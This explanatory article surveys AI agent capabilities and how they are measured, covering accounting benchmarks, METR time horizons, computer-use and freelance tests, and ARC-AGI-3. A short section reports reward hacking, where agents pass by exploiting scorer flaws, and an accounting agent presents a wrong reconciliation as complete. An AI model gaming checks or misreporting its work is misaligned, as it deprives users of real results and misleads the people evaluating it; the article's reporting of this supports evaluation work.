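# What AI agents can do now, what is still only promised, and how fast the gap is closing

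## What an AI agent is and when a capability counts as realised

An AI agent is a computer system in which an artificial intelligence (AI) model chooses and carries out a series of actions, using software tools, to reach a goal someone has given it. The tools may include a web browser, a file system, an email account, a company's accounting software, or a command line for running code the agent has written. Agents began to spread in late 2023, after OpenAI gave developers a way to let large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) call outside software. Their first large uses in business were programming and customer support. Developers promise far more, including agents that handle a person's money or do original research. Some of what they promise is already routine, some has happened only in tests, and some has not happened at all, but a claim that agents "can"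 do something may refer to any of the three.

The word "agent" was vague for a long time. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) starts from the definition in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, where an agent is anything that perceives its environment through sensors and acts on it through effectors. That definition includes a thermostat. The programmer Simon Willison avoided the term for about two years because he considered it a buzzword, then settled on a short definition in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition* (2025): "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal."

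That definition separates agents from plain chatbots and conventional automation. A plain chatbot answers and then waits for the next message. Conventional automation carries out a plan that someone wrote beforehand, whereas an agent makes the plan and then carries it out. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #1* distinguishes automation from agents in this way but notes that the border is gradual. Many current chatbots search the web and run code within a single answer, so their users are already working with an agent, usually without noticing.

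### The loop, in one real run

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) includes part of an agent's run on a bookkeeping task, in which the loop is easy to follow. The agent received a short written request to compare a fictional law firm's record of costs paid on behalf of clients with its general ledger (the master record of its accounts) and find any costs the firm had booked incorrectly. Nobody told the agent which files to read.

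The software around the model put this request into a prompt, the text that the model receives, and gave the model a set of tools. The model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, replied with a sentence about its plan and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here for a list of the files. Because a model only produces text and cannot open a file itself, the software executed the request, added the result to the prompt and queried the model again. The model then used the file list to choose its next step, which was to open the workbook on client costs. It went on to the year-end balances, filtered the ledger for one lawsuit, and later wrote a small program to search for similar costs in other cases. After 19 turns and 41 tool calls, it produced a message with no tool call, which the software treats as the final answer, and the run stopped.

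Nearly all agents follow this cycle, according to The Decoder, which bases its description on OpenAI's documentation for the programming agent Codex. A run can also stop at a limit (500 steps in the accounting test), and many agents pause at set points for a person to make a decision.

The law firm's agent got the answer wrong. It reported that only the labels on three entries, worth $2,950, needed correcting. It missed $23,500 in fees for contract lawyers that the firm had booked as an expense instead of as a cost to recover from the client. The agent never opened the document that showed this, and it took a zero balance in the relevant account as evidence that no correction was needed, when the error had caused the zero balance. Its answer met 11 of the 24 marking criteria.

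### Terms

The *model* is the trained program that turns a prompt into text, including plans and tool calls. The *harness* is the surrounding software that assembles the prompt, executes tool calls, keeps notes and controls which actions the model may take without permission. The harness matters more for some models than for others. When Benchek and colleagues replaced their simple harness with one modelled on a finance company's, scores rose by 1.2 percentage points on average, but Grok 4.5 gained 7.5.

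The *context window* is the amount of text a model can take in at once. Every tool result adds to the prompt, so a long job eventually fills the window. The harness then has to summarise earlier steps, at the risk of losing details, or save notes to files that a later session can read.

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method, which lets researchers compare systems. *Reinforcement learning* trains a model by having it try tasks and making the behaviour that scored well more likely.

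*Training compute* is the computation used to make a model, and *inference compute* is the computation used each time the model runs. More inference compute can improve results, up to a point. In the accounting test, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 met 11.8% of the marking criteria on a budget of $1 per task and 55.2% on a budget of $50. Muse Spark 1.1 met 47.2% at $1 and gained less than five percentage points over the same range.

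### Eight promised features

The promises about agents come down to eight features, some of them much older than the present systems:

1. Finishing software jobs that would take a skilled programmer hours to days.
2. Operating ordinary computer programs through the screen, as a person does with mouse and keyboard.
3. Taking an office project from brief to finished product, for instance a report or a budget that could go to a client without repairs.
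4. Spending money and using accounts on a person's behalf.
5. Working for days without help, which includes noticing and undoing the agent's own mistakes.
6. Learning on the job, so that the agent does a task better in its third month than in its first. Researchers call such lasting improvement after a model's release *continual learning*. Notes in a file are a partial substitute.
7. Judging what is worth doing, as opposed to doing what someone has asked for.
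8. Doing original research that specialists accept as both new and correct.

Robots are not on the list. Everything on it happens in software.

These features differ in how easy it is to tell whether the agent succeeded. Some consist mostly of *checkable tasks*, whose results a person or a program can quickly mark right or wrong, such as making code pass its tests or matching a ledger to a bank statement. Others consist mostly of *judgement tasks*, where only an expert or later events can show how good the result is. This affects training as well as testing, because reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt, and checkable tasks are easy to score.

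### Promised, shown, dependable, standard

Four words can keep the different meanings of "can" apart. They are working terms, with no official standing in the field.

- *Promised*: a developer has announced the feature, or people hope for it, and there is no documented success.
- *Shown*: an agent has done it at least once, under conditions that the testers disclosed.
- *Dependable*: agents do it so consistently that spot checks suffice. A person can look at a sample of the results and trust the rest.
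- *Standard*: widely used products include the feature, or it belongs to ordinary work.

Promised, shown and dependable form an order in which each requires more evidence than the last. Standard falls outside this order because it measures adoption, which can come before dependability or fail to follow it. A company can sell an agent that often errs if the buyer reviews everything it produces and still saves time. The Decoder describes a related arrangement, in which firms that find agents too unpredictable surround them with conventional automation. An agent may also do a job dependably for its developer but be too expensive or too much of a legal risk for anyone else.

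The dependable status has no fixed percentage either, since the tolerable error rate depends on how much damage an error does. An agent that files 95 of 100 emails correctly may need only an occasional check, while one that pays 95 of 100 suppliers correctly needs someone to check every payment. Which status counts as "realised" also depends on who is asking. A researcher who wants to know whether a capability is possible at all only needs it to have been shown, but an employer who hopes to stop checking the agent's work needs it to be dependable.

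### Published scales of autonomy

Researchers have proposed several scales for agents, most of which grade how much a person hands over to the agent. Feng and colleagues define five levels by the user's role. An *operator* plans the work and calls on the agent for help. A *collaborator* shares planning and execution with it. A *consultant* gives feedback and preferences while the agent leads. An *approver* steps in only to clear obstacles or sign off consequential actions, and an *observer* can read the logs and press an emergency off-switch. Feng and colleagues treat the level as a design decision, separate from the agent's ability. A simple agent that runs calculations unattended has more autonomy than a very capable one that has to ask before every action, so a high level is not evidence that an agent does good work. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026) applies the same distinction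 inside organisations. It rates what an agent can do on five levels and treats what the agent may do as a separate decision.

On other scales, autonomy and capability rise together. The scale in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, runs from a system that performs a single automated task to one that performs all tasks without oversight. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) treats being an agent as a matter of degree, with people giving up more control at each step. No system has reached the top of these scales, since fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. The survey also observes that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, which obscures the distinction that Feng and colleagues want to draw between the two.

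The scale Anthropic uses in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* is closer to a record of actual work. The research organisation Epoch AI developed it, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its levels, which run from AL0, with no AI involvement, to AL5, where AI works with no human in the loop. At AL3, the AI does large portions of a task under close direction. At AL4, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises, but the level doesn't specify how often that person has to correct the result.

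*Agents of Chaos* (2026) uses a six-level scale by Mirsky and places the agents it studied at level 2, which means they carry out well-defined sub-tasks by themselves. An agent at level 3 also recognises when a situation exceeds its competence and hands control to a person. An agent that did this reliably could be dependable even with a fairly modest success rate, because people would know which tasks it had failed to complete, whereas the bookkeeping agent above presented its wrong answer as a finished reconciliation.

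### An example: closing a small firm's books

Suppose a small firm asks an agent to close its monthly accounts. The agent has to record outstanding bills, match the ledger against bank statements and other records, assign costs to the right months, explain unusual movements and produce the reports. What evidence would put this feature in each status?

An announcement is enough for a capability to count as promised. *Digits Unveils Agentic Close for Accounting Firms* (Bramwell, 2026) reports the launch of an "end-to-end close system" that collects, books, reconciles, reviews and reports continuously. The launch establishes what the company offers, but not how often the books are correct.

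Closing the books would count as shown once an agent completed one full close, an accountant confirmed the result, and the testers disclosed the records, the number of attempts and any human help. Evidence for parts of the job is easier to find. In OnlyCFO's *How I Built AI Agents to Close the Books*, an anonymous finance chief describes an agent that cut one reconciliation from two hours to five minutes, using about 200 lines of written instructions and a direct connection to the company's ledger. That is one person's account of one company. The accounting benchmark provides stronger evidence. It has 160 tasks set in ten fictional companies, written and solved by experts with a median of 11 years' experience. Benchek and colleagues ran nine models eight times on every task. The best model on this measure, Muse Spark 1.1, fully solved 21.5% of the tasks at least once. On 58% of the tasks,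 every model failed every run. Each task covers only part of a close, so these results show only that agents have done some parts of the job.

The standard for dependable is much higher because, as Mercor's *Introducing new APEX-Accounting benchmark, built with Ramp* points out, accounts have to be right every time. The highest share of tasks solved on all eight runs was 2.6%, by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Some of the gap between 21.5% and 2.6% is arithmetic. An agent with an even chance on each independent try has a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in eight tries but a 0.4% chance of succeeding every time, so a single success is little evidence of dependability.

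The benchmark probably understates what agents would achieve on an average firm's books, since its makers favoured material on which three leading models had scored low. It also leaves out tasks in which the agent would need to ask a person a question, as bookkeepers constantly do. Better evidence would come from real month-end closes, with an accountant auditing a random sample. Ruling out a failure rate above 5% with 95% confidence takes about 60 faultless closes in a row. A single firm would need five years to produce that many, so the evidence would have to come from many firms at once.

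Whether a capability is standard depends on how many firms use it. In July 2026 Puzzle (2026) announced general availability of an agent system for the monthly close, in which nothing reaches the ledger until an accountant approves it. The company says one customer's close fell from 15–20 days to three to five. These are a vendor's claims, and its figure of more than 7,000 companies and accounting firms covers its whole platform, not just the closing agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco’s Close* relays a Microsoft case study of a larger business, a manufacturer that automated about 40% of its closing tasks across seven legal entities and also left exceptions and approvals to its staff.

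The supervised version of the feature could thus become standard while the unsupervised version is still only promised. The accountant's approval also does not show whether the agent is dependable. Feng and colleagues warn that approvers who lose interest start to rubber-stamp, and an accountant who has stopped reading the entries is relying on the agent whether or not it is dependable.

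## Timed tests of how long a task agents can finish

A result such as "21.5% of accounting tasks" is hard to compare with a score on another benchmark, and harder still to relate to a day's work. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit research group in Berkeley, California, instead rates agents by the length of task they can complete, where length is the time a skilled person needs. An agent's *time horizon* is the task length at which it succeeds at a stated rate, usually 50%. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The agent's own working time is not counted. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, where the group posts its estimates.

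### From task times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies on past data run 30 times as fast. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, the AI critic Gary Marcus describes one of the longest, which is to write code that matches payments in different currencies and from different time zones. Its instructions run to 3,000 words, and experts took 23 hours 37 minutes on average. A program scores the result of every task.

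To measure how long a task is, METR first times people doing it. It hired professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience and generally gave them the same instructions and tools as the agents. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, which a single very slow attempt affects less than it would an ordinary average. For 21 tasks, the researchers had to estimate the length themselves.

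Each agent then attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's later tests. Each run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks scored on a scale, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.

The last step is to fit a logistic curve, which is S-shaped and falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

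Here p is the probability of success and t is the time people need for the task. METR fits h and β to the agent's results. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and p is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The slope β, measured in logits per doubling of task length, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. A logit is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, so a 50% success rate is 0 logits and an 80% success rate is 1.39 logits.

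Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of four hours and a slope of 0.6. Raising its success rate from 50% to 80% takes 1.39 logits, and each halving of the task's length adds 0.6, so the four hours must be halved 2.31 times. That gives an 80% horizon of about 48 minutes. The same curve predicts 35% success on eight-hour tasks and 12% on forty-hour tasks.

The slope strongly affects the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that when METR first tested the model, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes but its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes. Those two values imply a slope of about 0.4.

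An agent's chance of success can vary widely among tasks as long as its 50% horizon. METR's GPT-5 agent had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the original suite. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found the same pattern throughout METR's data. All of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run succeeded independently with the probability given by METR's curve. Many of an agent's failures near its horizon therefore come from tasks it cannot do at all, and a second attempt at those tasks is little help.

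The logistic curve describes results without explaining them. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026), which applied the method to mathematical programming puzzles, likewise treats horizons as summaries of one benchmark that depend on the people used for comparison and the family of tasks. The curve also doesn't show how the risk of failure builds up within a task. An agent might make fatal errors at a steady rate, or long tasks might contain something it was never able to do. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's individual runs, argues that researchers need repeated runs to tell these possibilities apart.

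### From two seconds to a working week

GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes. Between those dates, the horizon of the leading models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues calculated the interval by randomly resampling their task families, tasks and runs 10,000 times and repeating the analysis on each sample. They trust the trend more than any single model's horizon, because a suite that happens to contain easy tasks raises every model's result.

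In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, with 228 tasks, including 31 of eight hours or more, up from 14. On the new suite, time horizons doubled every 131 days for models since 2023 and every 89 days for models since 2024, compared with 165 and 109 days on the old suite, so part of the apparent speed-up came from changing the tasks. The doubling time for the full series since 2019 was still about 196 days. Estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. METR had no rigid rule for choosing tasks and thinks the new ones probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty.

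On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that keeps fitted slopes from becoming extreme. The correction lowered recent models' values by up to 20%.

By then the best models were becoming too capable for the suite to measure well. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, twice that of the previous leader from two months earlier, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, notes that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. He quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In May, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR warned on its chart that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

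*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented a new edition of METR's evaluations on 20 November 2026. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that the suite now includes tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended tasks. Citing The Information, *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. It gives no confidence interval for either figure.

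| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6–6.9 min | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min–1 h 46 min | METR |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min–3 h 21 min | METR |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min–8 h | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min–12 h 9 min | METR |
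| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5–66 h | Lee |
| Claude Mythos Preview | spring 2026 | roughly 16 h | at the edge of the suite's range | Faster, Please! |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | about a working week | – | Faisal |

The first five rows use Time Horizon 1.1 before the March correction, and the last row uses the November suite, so the table combines slightly different measures.

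A doubling time of seven months multiplies the horizon by about 3.3 in a year, and one of 3.6 months multiplies it by 10. January's 89-day doubling time would have multiplied it by 17. The November figure therefore confirms that growth since 2024 has been much faster than the original trend, but it is not evidence that growth accelerated further during 2026. Some press accounts, including Faisal's, attribute a four-month doubling time to METR's original chart, which makes the change since 2025 look smaller than it was.

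### Few long tasks, and lengths that nobody timed

To estimate an agent's horizon, METR needs both tasks that the agent can do and tasks that it can't. Once the agent solves most of the longest tasks, there is little data to limit how high the estimate can go. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a member of METR's staff, reports that METR's dataset had 19 software engineering tasks with an estimated length of more than eight hours. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time, but only four reliably. The five unsolved tasks are a weak basis for the upper limit of 66 hours in the table. METR's figures alone don't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, already had the horizon that the press reported for GPT-6 Astra in November.

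METR foresaw this problem. Its *February 2026 progress report* (2026) notes that the tasks behind the original calculation had mostly taken people eight hours or less, and concludes that the group must build much longer ones. But timing a single attempt at a forty-hour task means paying a professional for a week, and the attempt may fail. In the original study, people succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on the two suites of longer tasks.

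METR has relied increasingly on estimates of how long tasks take people. In Time Horizon 1.1, it had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more. Nguyen and Fithian report that experts estimated 29% of the task lengths across the whole suite, compared with about an eighth in the original study.

If every human time were too long by the same factor, every horizon would be too long by that factor, but the doubling time would not change. The doubling time does change if the factor varies with the length of the task. Kwa and colleagues encountered this problem when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of repairs to open-source software for which annotators had estimated the times. The horizon appeared to double about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks for 2024 models, probably because the annotators had underestimated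 how long the easiest tasks take. That would make the weaker models' horizons too short and overstate the growth from them.

The November suite could have the opposite weakness in its longest tasks, though this would probably have only a modest effect on the trend. Going from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's one hour to a forty-hour week in about 18 months takes 5.3 doublings, or one every 3.4 months. If the tasks rated at a week really took people half a week, there would be 4.3 doublings, or one every 4.2 months. Growth would still be rapid, but the claim that agents can finish a week's task would overstate the task's length by a factor of two.

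Measured times have their own biases. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that METR based its results on a very small and biased sample of its own peers, and concludes that the benchmark reveals almost nothing about AI's wider effects. The sample is narrow, since most of the people had attended one of the world's top 100 universities. METR also drops failed attempts, which may make hard tasks look shorter, because the people who would have needed longest are often the ones who give up. METR thinks its times are more likely too long, since its contractors lack the background of someone who does the job every day. These objections cast serious doubt on what "two hours" means, but much less on the trend, unless the bias varies with task length.

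### How METR scores cheating

Some agents get a passing score without doing the task, for instance by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program. Researchers call this *reward hacking*. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to find suspicious runs, and several human reviewers then decide whether to change the score.

How evaluators score runs in which a model cheated can affect the result more than any other source of error. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, its estimates of the 50% horizon ranged from about 11 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored those runs. The gap is more than four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the rate METR reported in November.

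Counting a cheating run as a failure lowers the horizon, and counting it as a success raises it. Neither choice quite measures what the model can do, because an agent that took a shortcut may or may not have been able to finish the task without it. For someone who wants to hand over work, the lower figure is the relevant one, because an agent that fakes a result has not delivered it. The range is probably so wide because the suite had few tasks that the best models still failed, so a handful of changed scores could move the whole upper part of the curve.

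### Whether human time measures difficulty

Marcus considers the approach fundamentally flawed because it measures a problem's difficulty by how long a human expert needs to solve it. A task can take a person a long time because it involves a lot of typing, and a short task can require one insight that a model lacks.

Within METR's suite, the time a task takes a human predicts agents' success well. Kwa and colleagues found that average success falls steadily as the logarithm of human time rises, with an R² of about 0.8, meaning that this relationship accounts for about 80% of the variation. Nguyen and Fithian point to only weak correlations elsewhere, in METR's own tests of video understanding and in a study of a broad range of economically relevant tasks.

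Nguyen and Fithian, statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, then reanalyzed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models without METR's assumption that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty for an AI. Their main statistical model estimates a separate difficulty for each task from the results of every AI that attempted it, and fits a flexible curve that converts human time into difficulty.

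The curve rises in nearly a straight line over most of the range, but it is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. For an AI model, a typical half-hour task in METR's suite was barely harder than a typical two-minute one. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Nguyen and Fithian tested their curve by fitting it to some families of tasks and using it to predict results on the others. It did better than METR's type of curve on all 12 measures.

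The correction mostly affects models of the GPT-4 era, with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. Some of their revised horizons fall outside METR's original confidence intervals, while the old and new curves for the strongest models nearly coincide. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. They also estimated each model's underlying ability from its results across all the tasks, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart is therefore a good record of how fast ability has grown on these tasks, although the horizons it gives in minutes for GPT-4-era models are doubtful.

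Their finding also casts doubt on extrapolations from the November suite. Kwa and colleagues extrapolated in 2025 that agents would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Starting from a forty-hour horizon in September 2026 and doubling every 3.6 months, the same calculation gives spring 2027. Both dates assume that longer tasks keep getting harder at the same rate. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume this beyond the 30 hours that the earlier suite covered. If difficulty is flat between a day and a week, as it was between 2 and 30 minutes, a small gain in ability could extend the horizon across that whole range. The horizon could also stall while the models kept improving, if difficulty rises steeply there.

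### Why a one-week horizon does not replace a week's worker

METR rejects the idea that an agent with an eight-hour horizon could automate all jobs, and its reasons apply equally to a forty-hour horizon. One reason is that the horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are new to the project, whom METR compares to new hires or freelancers. METR tested how much this matters on a small set of repairs to its own software. Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. The agents' success rates were in line with the contractors' times but worse than the maintainers' times would have predicted. If the same ratio held for longer tasks, which the experiment did not test, forty hours of a newcomer's work would take an experienced employee between two and eight hours.

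A working week also differs from these tasks because it usually consists of many smaller tasks that depend on one another and on other people, rather than one forty-hour assignment with complete instructions. As Lee notes, the goals may also change along the way. Under METR's definition, a thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a long task. An agent could therefore have a week-long horizon on self-contained programming projects and still fail at the sequence of meetings, requests and corrections that fills an employee's week.

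Kwa and colleagues tried to measure part of this difference. They rated their longer tasks on 16 factors that make work "messy", such as novelty, limited resources and an environment that changes while the agent is working. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of equal length, but their performance improved at a similar rate on both, with no sign of a plateau. This gives some reason to expect that agents will eventually be able to do messy work, though later than tidy work. The evidence is limited because even the messiest tasks were scored automatically. In follow-up work, METR found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the whole product instead of running a scoring program. In the November edition, the models were still weaker at judgement tasks than at coding.

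Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this need for automatic scoring biases benchmarks towards clear-cut tasks, so they exaggerate what agents can do at work. Recent results support his view that the gap between benchmarks and real work is large. OpenAI's agents complete only 35% of research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a report on the Russian technology site iXBT. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six current models on Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. Naam also claims that the gap is widening, which would contradict Kwa and colleagues' finding that agents improved at similar rates on messy and tidy tasks.

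## Tests of office work, unfamiliar settings and judgement

METR's time horizons come almost entirely from software work, and the same agents can have much shorter horizons on other kinds of work. *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (METR, 2025) applied the same calculation to other benchmarks, including science questions, mathematics contests, competitive programming and *computer use*, in which a model looks at the screen and uses a mouse and keyboard. The best models of mid-2025 had horizons of roughly one to three hours on science, mathematics and programming, close to their result on METR's own tasks. Their horizons on computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, a few minutes at most.

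Horizons in computer use were growing about as fast as those in software, so the 40- to 100-fold gap between them can be expressed as a delay. A factor of 40 is 5.3 doublings, and a factor of 100 is 6.6. An agent's computer use would trail its programming by about two years if horizons double every four months, and by three to four years if they double every seven. METR expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude. An agent that finishes a week-long programming task might therefore still fail at a half-hour job in an old-fashioned expenses portal.

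### Using a computer through the screen

For some time the usual test of computer use was OSWorld, a set of 369 tasks that take people a median of about two minutes each. People complete about 73% of them. When Epoch AI discussed the benchmark in 2025, the best systems completed a little over 40%. By mid-2026 Claude Opus 4.8 scored 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected edition of the same test, and agents appeared to have more or less mastered using a desktop computer.

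XLANG Lab and collaborators' *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) challenges that impression with 108 much longer tasks. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, 48 times as long as in the original. In one task, the agent must claim back an expense. It has to follow a PDF tutorial, use a clumsy reimbursement portal, find the right amount among messy receipts, and trace the order through email and bank accounts. Partway through, an email arrives that changes what the claim should contain. The agent also has to recover employee details from an earlier report and notice an inconsistency that only the user can resolve. It can question a simulated user, who knows a limited set of facts.

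Agents are marked only on the final state of the computer, which is compared with a list of checkpoints, 27 per task on average. The *partial score* is the share of the available credit that the agent earns, and *full completion* requires all of it. Programs do most of the checking. For points that a program can't settle, such as whether an email suits the situation, a language model answers a list of yes-or-no questions. These points make up 11.5% of the total.

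In the first results, from June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 fully completed the most tasks, 20.6%, with a partial score of 54.8%. GPT-5.5 levelled off near 13% but used less than a fifth as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes). On the longest tasks, the full completion rate fell almost to zero even where partial scores stayed high.

Someone who wants an agent to handle an expense claim needs the full-completion figure, because a claim with the right receipts but the wrong amount has to be redone. The partial score is better for tracking progress, since it separates an agent that missed one check from one that achieved nothing. If the completed tasks earned full credit, the others had an average partial score of about 43%, so most of them can't have been near misses.

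The agents carried out individual steps well and rarely failed by clicking in the wrong place, but they dropped constraints from the instructions, missed information that arrived during the task, guessed when they should have asked the user, and skipped the final checks. They used less than 7% of their budget to find and fix their own errors.

These scores roughly fit the ratio that METR found a year earlier. If the leading models had a software horizon of 16 hours, their computer-use horizon would be 40 to 100 times shorter, or 10 to 24 minutes. With a slope of 0.6, METR's curve then predicts 12% to 23% success on a 1.6-hour task. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the tasks vary considerably in length and XLANG Lab and collaborators found that agents often failed on tasks that people find easy. But there is no sign here that computer use had caught up with programming.

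It is less certain how well the tasks represent professional work. A small group of trained annotators produced about 90% of them, after learning each field from online tutorials, documentation and their own experiments with the software. Only a small fraction came from interviews with practitioners. The tasks are at least solvable, since two people independently completed each one from start to finish.

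Stronger models have appeared since June. In a November round-up of tests and reactions in his newsletter, thezvi, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz judges GPT-6.2 Astra very good at computer use. He also reports that it scored 37.6%, four times the previous best, on the "alignment" measure of GDPx, a benchmark whose tasks include healthcare and insurance work. Much of the gain came from asking for permission before acting and not leaking personal data. Agents may therefore be becoming less likely to guess instead of asking, although 37.6% is still a low score.

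### Freelance projects and professional documents

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 projects that freelancers had already been paid to do, including architectural plans, animations, video editing and data analysis. The median project had taken the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. Each agent received the original brief and input files. Human evaluators compared its work with the freelancer's and decided whether a reasonable client would have accepted it. Manus, the best agent of October 2025, met that standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Many of the others came back with corrupt files, missing parts or amateurish work.

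A month earlier OpenAI had published GDPval, which gave a very different impression of the same generation of models. GDPval covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US gross domestic product. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work, such as a legal brief, a nursing care plan or a slide deck. Other professionals in the same occupation then compared the model's work with a human expert's, without knowing which was which. Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time. OpenAI later reported 70.9% for its own GPT-5.2 in December 2025 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4 in March 2026. By November 2026 OpenAI had moved on to a second version, which thezvi's list of launch benchmarks marks as internal, so outsiders cannot easily check the newest scores.

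The difference between 2.5% and 47.6% comes mostly from the tasks, since the models came out within a few months of one another. GDPval tasks mostly produce documents, spreadsheets and slides, while many of the freelance projects need animation, sound or three-dimensional design, where an agent has to look at or listen to its own work to judge it. In GDPval, nobody asks for changes after the work is delivered, and a single request includes the necessary files and complete instructions, whereas real briefs tend to leave things out.

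The two scores also measure different things. GDPval's score is a win rate against human work, so it depends on how good that work is. A model can beat a mediocre report with one that a client would still return, or lose to an excellent report with one that the client would have used. A win rate of 83% doesn't mean that the model can do 83% of a job, or that 83% of its work needs no corrections. The Remote Labor Index is closer to what an employer wants to know, because it measures whether a client would accept the work.

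But its 2.5% figure predates every model now in the lead. It is good evidence that agents could do almost none of this freelance work in October 2025, but it reveals little about what they can do in December 2026. Hong's recent trial, which no current model passed, is a better guide to the present, although it covers only Epoch AI's own work.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar environment

Unlike these tests, which all give the agent a goal in words, ARC-AGI-3, made by the non-profit ARC Prize, provides no instructions. It consists of small hand-made environments that resemble video games, all of which people can solve. The player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* lists the abilities this requires: exploring an interface, inferring rules from sparse feedback, forming and testing hypotheses, recovering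 from wrong assumptions, and applying what was learned on one level to the next. The environments avoid cultural knowledge, so a model gains little from having been trained on most of the internet.

ARC Prize scores efficiency as well as success. For each level an agent finishes, it divides the number of actions a person needs by the number the agent took, and squares the result. An agent that takes ten times as many actions as a person scores 1% for that level. An agent can therefore finish levels and still get a very low score on this test.

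ARC Prize's launch paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reported a best score of 0.37% in March, and its April revision reported 0.50%, for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% in July, according to ARC Prize's post on that model. In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the same day, 62.7% and 99.9%.

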